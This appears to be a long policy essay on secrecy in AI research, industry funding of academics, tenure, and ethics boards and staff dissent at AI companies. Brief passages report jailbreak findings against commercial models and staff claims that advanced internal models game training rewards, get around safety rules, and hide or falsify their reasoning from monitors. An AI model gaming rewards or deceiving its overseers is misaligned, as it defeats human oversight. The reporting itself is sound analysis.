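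Briefing independent cryptographers would bring the matter closer to peer review. A small group could confirm that the attack works, judge how much others need to know, and tell the public whether the companies' account is fair. Each extra person briefed might leak the method, as the unilateralist's curse implies. But some clues are already public. The NSA has told operators to remove several specific encryption methods, and Prince named two, so rivals can work out where to look, much as Soviet physicists did when fission papers disappeared.

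The government may be taking the decision away from the companies. The companies' joint statement announced no pause in research, but Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the NSA has already shut down their AI cryptography research and proposed rules for future work. That would be much stricter than the 1981 scheme, under which an author could ignore the agency's advice.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing research. Shafi Goldwasser, a professor at MIT, won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She supports responsible disclosure, in which researchers hold back details while others assess a threat and prepare for it, but not slowing discovery itself. She argues that people trust encryption because it has survived attacks, so researchers have to keep attacking it.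 She also argues that a pause would bind only those who respect it, because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few companies. Her argument is persuasive for research that defenders can use, but it offers little guidance when a discovery helps attackers and nobody yet has a remedy. Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a stake in the subject.

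Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser in defence of testing their models. She also attributes the strength of modern cryptography to open inquiry and independent peer review, and the withheld findings have had neither in public. In computer security, a delay in publication usually ends on a set date or when a fix is ready. The companies' statement sets neither a date nor a condition for publishing the methods. The migration of the most important systems would be a natural condition, and stating it would let outsiders check later whether the companies had kept their word.

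### Unpublished safety research and private sharing

Companies have a weaker case for withholding research that would help others make their models safer. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six US universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178, or 12 per cent, as work on safety and reliability. They found that companies increasingly concentrated on testing and adjusting models before release and paid less attention to problems that appear afterwards, with large gaps in areas such as health care, finance and misinformation. University researchers cannot easily fill these gaps, because the companies hold the records of how people use their products.

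Published papers cannot show how much safety research companies have kept private. Companies may withhold research for several reasons, only some of which concern danger. A detailed description of a system that monitors users could help people evade it. A method for making a model safer can also make it a better product. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a technique for training AI systems on human preferences, and OpenAI later used a version of it to make ChatGPT follow instructions. A company that made such a discovery today would be tempted to keep it secret. Companies may also withhold results because they are embarrassing, as DeepMind staff described in their complaints about Gemini. Those results are often the ones that regulators and other researchers most need.

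The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, lets members share information with one another that they do not make public. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people who might misuse the models, and new capabilities that cause concern. This can warn other companies quickly without informing criminals.

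Private sharing works better for information that companies withhold because it is dangerous than for information they withhold for commercial reasons. The Forum's members are competitors, and each decides what to share. A company that kept a useful safety method to itself would face no inspection like those that nuclear operators accept from INPO, and the Forum has no regulator behind it to act on what it learns. University researchers and companies outside the Forum, such as xAI, do not receive what members share. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement has led to much sharing.

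Public comparison puts a little pressure on these companies. The five Forum members scored in the 2025 Transparency Index finished in the middle of the ranking. The researchers who run the index suggest that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one. If so, peers can shame a company into disclosing about as much as its rivals do, but not into disclosing more.

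### When academics stop sharing

Secrecy and speed in companies can also change what academics are willing to share. Mathematicians often discuss promising problems long before solving them, because a colleague may see a way forward. AI companies can now take up those problems very quickly. IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026) reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, criticised OpenAI's release of hundreds of AI-written proofs and warned that it could disrupt research and discourage young scholars.

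OpenAI was sharing results in this case, as Merton's norm of common ownership requires. But under that norm, people who share are also supposed to get credit in return. A mathematician who spends years identifying a good problem may get little recognition for finding it if a company's model solves it first. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, has warned that mathematicians may stop sharing promising problems.

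Such a refusal would withhold one of the few things academics have that a frontier company might want. It would be a weak sanction, because companies can draw on decades of published problems and look for new ones themselves. Other mathematicians would suffer more than the companies, especially students who depend on their teachers and colleagues for problems to work on.

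## Industry money, careers and tenure in academic AI

Academic AI researchers often need a great deal from AI companies, unlike mathematicians, who need little from them and so can keep problems to themselves. Companies pay for some of the researchers' work, own the computers that the largest experiments require, and hire their students. These academics also referee papers, sit on ethics panels and advise governments. If they came to serve the companies' interests, every mechanism that relies on independent peers would work less well.

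### Capture without bribery

A company can influence a research field without changing anyone's mind. It can give grants to researchers whose questions it already likes, who then hire more students and publish more than colleagues without grants. Owning the computers has a similar effect, because researchers choose questions they have the equipment to answer. Hiring academics removes some potential critics and may make students reluctant to offend a future employer. Researchers also compare AI systems on standard tests called benchmarks, so a company that pays for the tests, or is the only one that can afford a top score, helps decide what counts as progress.

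| Route | What would count for capture | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Funded researchers reach kinder conclusions about the funder than others who study the same question | Funded researchers criticise their funders as often as others do |
| Computing power | Academics drop questions that companies will not lend machines for | Academics keep the same questions when they get public machines |
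| Hiring | Critics leave more often than others, or go quiet before they apply for jobs | Leavers were no more critical than those who stayed |
| Benchmarks | Academics neglect harms that the standard tests leave out | Academics write tests that embarrass companies, and others adopt them |

Most studies count the ties between companies and academics. These counts show how much opportunity there is for capture, but few researchers have measured the outcomes in the table.

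### Who pays

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, checked websites and CVs to see whether each tenure-track research professor of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies.

| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
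| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

The last column shows what the share would be if none, or all, of the unknown cases had company funding. Even the lowest figures are substantial. But professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have company funding than other AI professors, so the table is no evidence that companies singled out ethicists. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted student fellowships, internships and past jobs, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with a known history had some tie to a company. That measure counts a summer internship ten years ago the same as a current grant.

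Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies to the tobacco industry, which had spent more than $130 million on independent research by 1986. Litigation in the 1990s revealed that the people choosing the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine is addictive. Nobody has published similar evidence about AI grants. Leaked documents show that Google told scientists to "strike a positive tone", but those scientists were its own employees. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies intend to distort research, and they stress that a funding tie does not call anyone's integrity into question.

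Some company money goes to institutions. Google sponsored all three of the first meetings of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, counts more than 100 US colleges and universities that have received gifts from Meta or from Mark Zuckerberg's personal philanthropy. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee, argues that companies sponsor research to muffle critics and fend off regulation, according to Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*

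One of the clearest warnings about industry's influence comes from researchers with company funding. Nur Ahmed and colleagues at MIT describe companies' growing dominance of AI research in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*. They disclose that their project receives grants from Microsoft, IBM and Accenture. Whittaker could reply that funding a few critics makes a company look tolerant. It is better to compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers, because no evidence could count against capture if both criticism and silence were treated as signs of it.

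Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 and found that about 10 per cent named a company funder. The share rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then slipped to 9 per cent in 2022, around the time companies began to publish less. These figures are probably too low, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder or receive computing time instead of money. The database also did not include NeurIPS papers.

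Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with none. The gap is partly due to useful tools, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch, which researchers cite whenever they use it. Gnewuch and Ruas call company-funded research insular because it cites other company-funded work about two percentage points more than the average for all papers. They describe this as moderate, and papers in the other two groups cited their own group disproportionately even more. If company-funded papers cited mainly each other, the two-point difference should be much larger.

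### The parallel with drug trials

Medical researchers have directly measured whether sponsors get more favorable conclusions. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017, combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption*, a later article on the pharmaceutical industry, puts the number of trials those papers covered at more than 8,000.

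Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 per cent of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

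Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference between sponsored and other studies. Sponsored studies were about as good as others at assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. A company can influence the published results before a trial starts, by choosing a weak rival drug for comparison, or after it ends, by leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. The difference could also be innocent, because companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work. Either way, a referee who checks only whether a study's methods were sound would miss the pattern, and so would the AI conferences' checklists.

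The parallel with AI is imperfect because much AI research does not evaluate any company's product. Drug trials test a named product against an alternative, and most disclose who paid, so reviewers can compare them by funder. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that less is known about how sponsorship affects basic science. The closest AI equivalent to a drug trial is a safety evaluation of a released model. A researcher could apply Cochrane's method by collecting evaluations of the same models and comparing those the developers paid for with the rest.

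### Computers, benchmarks and the choice of questions

In 2021 companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, according to Brookings. Companies built 96 per cent of the largest AI models that year, up from 11 per cent in 2010. On 20 benchmarks, companies held or shared the lead 26 per cent of the time in 2013 and 90 per cent in 2022. The share of papers at ten leading conferences with an industry co-author grew more slowly, from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020.

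Public money is small by comparison. Ahmed and colleagues recommend a shared national computing service for academics, for which US planners proposed $2.6 billion over six years. Sanders and Schneier report in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (2026) that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI tools in 2025. The service's annual cost would be about 0.1 per cent of that.

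Dependence on companies' computers and money seems to narrow what researchers study. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews work finding that AI research, especially with company involvement, increasingly concentrates on a few tasks and methods. But Yamauchi and Katsurai's *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 20,549 papers from two conferences, including 1,919 that company and university researchers wrote together. Academics led most of the joint papers, and the joint papers' content did not differ significantly from that of the others. The method may have missed subtle differences, and an academic lead author could be a student on a company internship.

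If companies controlled the agenda through benchmarks and money, universities would be expected to neglect the same harms that companies do. Data from Strauss and colleagues allow a partial test. Their sample contains 2.3 papers from the six universities for every one from the five companies, after dividing credit among co-authors. The universities produced 53 papers on misinformation to the companies' 8, and 53 on medical uses to the companies' 9. Academics also did most of the work on ethics and bias. However, companies produced nearly as many papers as universities on whether models state things accurately (24 against 28).

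This counts against complete capture, but only 6 per cent of the academic papers covered any of these high-risk uses, compared with 4 per cent of company papers. Companies also devoted a larger share of their work to safety and reliability overall, 16 per cent against 12 per cent for academics. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' focus on work done before release partly to a preoccupation with unlikely catastrophes. A reader who finds those catastrophes plausible would think the companies were working on the most important problem.

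The evidence of company influence is stronger for one prominent benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score, and later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the questions. The funding does not show that the score was wrong, but other companies and academics were using a test that one competitor had paid for.

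### What companies contribute

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, joined Google from the University of Toronto in 2013. There he and two colleagues developed a way to train a small model to imitate a large one, building on an idea from Cornell nearly a decade earlier. Google wanted models that could run on phones, and it had the speech data and computers to test the method. A conference rejected their paper, which has since been cited more than 14,000 times.

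Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, identified 3,965 AI researchers who worked for a company and a university at the same time, and compared the papers each wrote with the two teams. This largely removes the effect of companies hiring better researchers. In the raw data, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations and others averaged 38. For the same researcher, company involvement raised citations by 12 to 44 per cent, depending on the calculation. Most of the raw gap was therefore due to who the companies hired, but the companies' data, engineers and computers also seem to have helped.

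Company involvement also led the same researchers to write more about language processing and engineering, and less about problems in medicine, biochemistry and physics. Companies can give researchers better tools and sometimes better questions, but can also draw them away from questions the companies do not need answered. Citations measure how useful other researchers find a paper, but they are weak evidence of whether researchers remain free to publish unwelcome results.

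### Who leaves

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census data on jobs and pay, and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. Industry employed 48 per cent of them in 2001 and 68 per cent in 2019. Between 2001 and 2021, annual earnings for the top 1 per cent rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. The industry figures exclude unexercised stock options.

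Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who went to companies with academics who changed universities, so everyone in the comparison had chosen to move. Three years later, those in industry were publishing 65 per cent fewer papers a year than those who had changed universities, obtaining over six times as many patents (from a low starting point) and earning 63 per cent more. The two groups had followed similar trends before they moved, which makes it more likely that going to industry caused the differences.

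Peer review helps companies choose which AI researchers to hire. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares authors whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar authors whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within three years by two to six percentage points. Acceptance is one of the main rewards that peers can give, and it also makes researchers more likely to leave for employers who publish less. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that these moves reduce the number of published AI papers by about 1,000 a year.

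*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki and colleagues, 2025) finds that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move to industry. Yue's results seem to contradict this, perhaps because the researchers he studied had kept their university posts. People who leave entirely may lose the freedom to choose their own problems, while those with two employers can take some problems to each. Such joint posts may be getting rarer, though professors disagree about this in Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025).

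These studies record papers, patents and pay, but not whether the people who left had been critical of companies, so they cannot show that hiring silences critics. Still, a university loses an independent voice when an outspoken researcher leaves for a company, whatever the company's motive for hiring them.

### What tenure was meant to protect

Tenure is universities' main protection against pressure from funders, and American professors demanded it partly because of wealthy donors. In 1900 Jane Stanford, the widow of a railway magnate and the only active trustee of Stanford University, forced out the economist Edward Ross. He had supported public ownership of railways and attacked Asian immigration in racist terms. The philosopher Arthur Lovejoy resigned in protest, and in 1915 he helped found the American Association of University Professors (AAUP).

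The association's 1915 declaration claimed three freedoms for professors: to do research, to teach, and to speak in public. It argued that trustees have no more right to dictate the conclusions of the professors they appoint than a president has to dictate the rulings of the federal judges he appoints. It also held that only fellow scholars should judge whether a professor was fit to stay. The declaration warned that private universities might suppress opinions that threatened their donors' business interests, and that state universities might do the same for politicians.

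The 1940 statement built on these ideas, and many universities adopted its terms in their own rules, where courts can enforce them as part of a contract. The association itself can only investigate a university and add it to a public list of censured institutions.

That sanction has sometimes come late. In 1949 the University of Washington dismissed three tenured professors during an investigation of Communists, and the association did not report on that era's dismissals until 1956. Tenure has worked better in quieter times, when a university has little to gain from breaking its own rules.

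Tenure protects a professor's job but not the money to do research. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that tobacco companies worked with politicians to cut off federal funding for Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco who studied the harms of smoking. He kept his post, but losing funding can end the research of a scientist who needs a laboratory.

The case of Nancy Olivieri shows how a university seeking a company's money can fail to support a researcher in a dispute with that company. Olivieri, a blood specialist at the University of Toronto and its affiliated children's hospital, concluded in 1996 that a drug she was testing for the company Apotex could be failing some patients. Apotex ended the trials and threatened to sue if she told the patients. The university was negotiating a large donation from Apotex at the time, and an inquiry for Canada's association of university teachers later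 found that it had not given her effective support. The hospital removed her as head of her programme in January 1999 but restored her authority within weeks after eminent scientists from abroad intervened, and this pressure from colleagues helped her more than her formal academic rights did.

### A shrinking protection

Tenure covers a much smaller share of American academics than it used to. The AAUP found that 39 per cent of faculty had full-time tenured posts in 1987 and 24 per cent in 2021. The share on temporary or part-time contracts, or in other posts that cannot lead to tenure, rose from 47 to 68 per cent. Universities have mostly done this by hiring more people into posts without tenure, rather than by dismissing tenured faculty.

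Some states have attacked tenure more directly. Wisconsin removed it from state law in 2015 and left the university's governing board to define it. In 2021 Georgia's board made it easier to dismiss tenured professors after a poor review, without the usual faculty hearing, and the AAUP censured the state's university system. In 2023 the Texas Senate voted to end tenure for new professors, but the law that passed kept tenure and set out broad grounds for dismissal. A 2025 Texas law reduced faculty senates, through which professors help govern their universities, to an advisory role.

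These laws do not apply to most of the leading AI departments. Of the six universities that Strauss and colleagues studied, four are private, and the other two are in California and Washington State, which have passed no similar laws. Those departments are more exposed to changes in funding. In the MIT Faculty Newsletter (2025), the chair of the faculty wrote that a new federal tax on endowments and possible changes to research funding could together reduce MIT's general budget by about one-sixth. A university that has to replace that money has more reason to accept company gifts.

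### Why it reaches few frontier researchers

Most AI researchers work in industry, where tenure does not exist. If half of the academic researchers in Akcigit and colleagues' figures for 2019 had tenure, they would make up only 16 per cent of all the AI researchers. The real share must be lower, because the academic group includes doctoral students and temporary teachers.

Many of the most promising researchers also leave before they could get tenure. Among academic AI researchers under 40, 6.6 per cent moved to industry in 2021, up from about 4.4 per cent in 2010. If the 2021 rate held throughout a seven-year probation, 38 per cent would leave before it ended, compared with 27 per cent at the 2010 rate. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, on Schneier on Security, cites a model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry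 the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

Established professors leave as well. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises a study in which Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 221 professors at North American universities who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018. Some go on leave from their university, as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford did to lead AI work at Google's cloud business. Tenure does not cover what they do at the company, which can still dismiss them or hold them to a confidentiality agreement. But they can quit more easily because they have a secure job to return to, so they risk much less by objecting than a company researcher without a university post.

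### What a tenured outsider can still do

Academics can test products that anyone can buy. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, then a student at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face-analysis systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Neither had tenure. The companies they named improved their systems, and other researchers adopted their approach. This counts against what the table calls capture through benchmarks.

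Outsiders can also learn about closed models by studying models that anyone can download. In 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, found strings of characters that made downloadable models answer harmful requests. Many of the same strings worked on ChatGPT and other commercial systems whose inner workings the researchers could not see. Kolter joined OpenAI's board the following year, which gave a prominent academic critic some authority inside a frontier company and a formal duty to it.

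Tenured professors can testify to legislators, warn the public, or refuse a company's money without losing their salaries. Two of them, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that advanced AI could become dangerous. Their position let them say so without an employer's approval, though they still had to argue from public evidence. Company researchers know far more about unreleased models, but can lose their jobs for discussing them.

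Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give verified academics limited samples of company usage records, with privacy protections, and let accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements. They also want legal protection for researchers who investigate and for companies that share records. Companies have little reason to volunteer records that could help someone sue them, so a law would probably have to require it. If companies could choose which academics got access, they could deny it to critics, as they can other favours.

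## Ethics boards and dissent inside AI companies

AI companies have let some critics inside by appointing outside experts to ethics boards and hiring researchers to look for harm in their products. These people can learn much more than a professor who tests a product from outside, but the company usually decides how long they stay and who hears their findings.

### What makes a board binding

Shareholders own a company, directors supervise it and managers run it. An ethics board has no automatic place in that structure, so its influence depends on how the company sets it up, especially who appoints the members, what information they can see, whether they can block a decision, and whether they can publish their views.

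Managers can dismiss the members of an internal ethics board, who are employees, or close the board. Outsiders are more secure if they serve fixed terms, choose their own successors and have funding that the company cannot withdraw. Meta's Oversight Board, which decides whether particular posts stay on Facebook and Instagram, has most of these protections. Meta paid several years of funding in advance into a separate trust, and a committee of the board selects new members.

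However, outside members usually know less than employees. Employees hear about problems from colleagues, while an outside board depends on what the company sends it. A company can leave out an awkward result or bury it in a long document. Most outside members also have other jobs. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and held two official meetings a year.

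Few ethics boards at AI companies can block anything, whereas an institutional review board can block a study directly. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, a committee of employees, recommends whether a project should go ahead. A company can sign a contract to obey an outside board, but if it breaks the contract, it will typically have to pay compensation and its decision will stand. Owning shares gives an outside body more control. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a special class of shares with which it elects some of the company's directors, and the original design would eventually let it elect most of them. But the trust does not rule on individual models, and a large enough majority of the other shareholders can change its rules without the trustees' consent.

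A board that cannot block a decision can still gain some leverage by publishing its views, since customers, staff and regulators may react. The company may then share less information with it, however. INPO kept its nuclear inspections confidential, but it could turn to a regulator. An ethics board that can neither publish its views nor turn to a regulator depends on the company's goodwill.

### Google's council and a disputed paper

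In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member outside council to advise it on the ethics of its AI work. The council was due to meet four times that year and could not block anything. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Some critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, before it had reviewed anything.

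In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues and the linguist Emily Bender on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases in their training text. Google reviews employees' papers before they go to a conference, and in November a manager told Gebru to withdraw this one or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google would not meet her conditions. In early December Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says that Google fired her.

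Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, wrote that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was submitted for internal review one day before the conference deadline instead of two weeks before, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Referees who find references missing usually ask authors to add them. The conference's referees accepted the paper, which became one of the best-known criticisms of language models. That year Google had also started requiring researchers to consult its legal, policy and public-relations staff about papers on "sensitive topics".

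More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and the conference, FAccT, suspended Google's sponsorship for 2021. Google promised clearer review procedures but did not reinstate Gebru. In February 2021 it dismissed her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google's researchers could not ignore their reviewers, as authors in the 1981 cryptography scheme could, because the reviewers worked for their employer.

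### Reviews that changed a release

In 2021 DeepMind prepared to release predictions from AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Before the release, a committee of DeepMind staff considered the possible harms, and the company consulted more than 30 outside experts in biology, security and ethics. DeepMind credits this process with shaping the release. The public database gives a confidence estimate for each part of a structure, and a European research institute hosts it free of charge.

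The only detailed account of that review is DeepMind's own, and the company gave up little by following the advice. It held back more in 2023 with AlphaMissense, a related system that predicts which small changes to human proteins cause disease. DeepMind published predictions for 71 million possible changes but did not release the trained model, saying it wanted to prevent unsafe uses. Withholding the model also protected whatever commercial value it had.

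In 2021, Reuters reported that review panels at Google, Microsoft and IBM had rejected or restricted several AI products. Google's cloud business turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, because the system might repeat past discrimination. Google also blocked new features for analysing people's emotions, Microsoft restricted software that imitates voices, and IBM refused a customer's request for an advanced facial-recognition system. The panels consisted of executives or other senior staff, so they had authority but were also part of the management they were checking. The companies gave up some sales, though none of the products was central to their business.

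### Axon's board resigns

Axon set up an ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The following year the board advised against putting facial recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 Axon proposed a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers, and the board voted eight to four against it. Weeks later a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced plans for Taser drones in schools without first consulting the board. Nine members resigned, and Smith paused the project within days.

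The board's vote had not stopped Smith, but the public resignations did. Members can resign only once, and their resignations effectively ended the board. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, which the board had advised against six years earlier. The technology had improved by then, and the board might have approved the trial if it had survived, but Axon no longer had to explain itself to the people who had objected.

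### OpenAI's directors and its staff

OpenAI's directors had much more power than any of these boards. They governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and they could dismiss the chief executive. Their duty was to humanity, ahead of investors. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors removed Sam Altman. They said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave staff no examples.

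More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, also signed it. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

In November 2023, most OpenAI employees threatened to resign unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had fired as chief executive. This was a rare case of frontier AI researchers and their colleagues acting together, and they overruled the company's formal check on its chief executive with a threat the company could not have survived. Their motives were probably mixed. Many trusted Altman or resented an unexplained decision, and employees were about to get a chance to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Managers would have had just as little choice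 if the same people had refused to work on an unsafe model, but the employees' wealth and careers give them more reason to resist a pause than to demand one.

The directors also seem to have lacked information. Helen Toner, one of those who left, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the events concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its powers. It attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about safety or the pace of development.

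### Departures from the safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than "shiny products".

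Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August. Its sources also said that staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o for safety before its launch. In October the company broke up its AGI Readiness team, which studied whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for human-level AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. He wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, though he still thought OpenAI was an exciting place for many kinds of work.

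OpenAI's catastrophic risk team lost two leaders in about a year. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the company moved Aleksander Madry to other work in July 2024 and that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by the following April. Candela stayed at the company and cheerfully described himself as an intern who had gone back to building things. People also leave safety jobs for ordinary reasons, so counting departures overstates the number of protests.

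A resignation deprives a company of a scarce employee and may alert the public. It also removes an internal critic, whom the company can replace with someone who has fewer objections. Someone who leaves in protest may have to choose between keeping their shares and speaking freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

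OpenAI's directors have since gained a more specific power through a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can delay a release until the company fixes a safety problem. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made that authority a condition of OpenAI's restructuring. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee is therefore strong on two of the four design choices, appointment and blocking, but weak on publication.

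### Unwelcome economics and partial tests

Company review of research has continued to cause disputes. WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become wary of publishing research that showed AI harming the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had left that September. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other member of his team had left.

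OpenAI replied that the team does rigorous work that helps the public understand how AI is changing the economy. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that a company that releases AI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. That aim is reasonable, but it also gives managers a reason to hold back any finding that has no solution yet. The public evidence consists of one farewell message and accounts from unnamed people. Checking these claims would require a list of studies the team finished but did not publish.

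Outside testers also see only part of what they need. In April 2026, it took the UK government's AI Security Institute six hours of expert effort to find a way to make OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comply with forbidden requests of all kinds. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version to confirm this, and OpenAI would have had no obligation to heed the result. The fix may well have worked. The institute had the skill and independence to judge it, but lacked the access to do so and the power to delay the launch.

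### Staff doubts in November 2026

In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that are far more powerful than the public ones and that staff have found difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some think researchers can fix this, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

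Two technical problems worry Mills's sources. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by going around safety rules. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it. If the sources are right, a review board could have every document the company holds and still not know what a model would do.

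OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. Some of the unnamed employees doubt these statements and fear that executives will put profit first. Some senior people have voiced the same worry openly. In September Anthropic's head of alignment research, which aims to make models do what people intend, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

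Mills's story cannot show what share of staff agree with its two dozen sources. That is a lot of sources for a news story, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and the sources may have come forward because they were worried. The story is better evidence that a serious dispute exists, since neither company denied one.

The staff are debating a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies. This would protect the public from misuse by customers, but employees would be almost the only people able to judge the models, because customers and academics could no longer test them. California requires large developers to report to the state every three months on the risks of models they use internally (METR, 2026), but the companies write those reports themselves.

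### What the cases leave out

Reporters learn about an ethics board when somebody resigns or leaks a document. If a board persuades a team to delay a product or remove a feature, people outside the company usually don't hear about it. The refusals at Google, Microsoft and IBM became public only because Reuters asked about them.

The public record of disputes inside AI companies could be misleading. Suppose that internal reviewers win 80 per cent of disputes, and that outsiders hear of half of their defeats but only one in twenty of their successes. For every 100 disputes, the public would learn of ten defeats and four successes, and would conclude that reviewers usually lose. Nobody knows the true figures. Some defeats also stay secret, because confidentiality agreements cover them or because employees don't raise concerns they expect managers to ignore.

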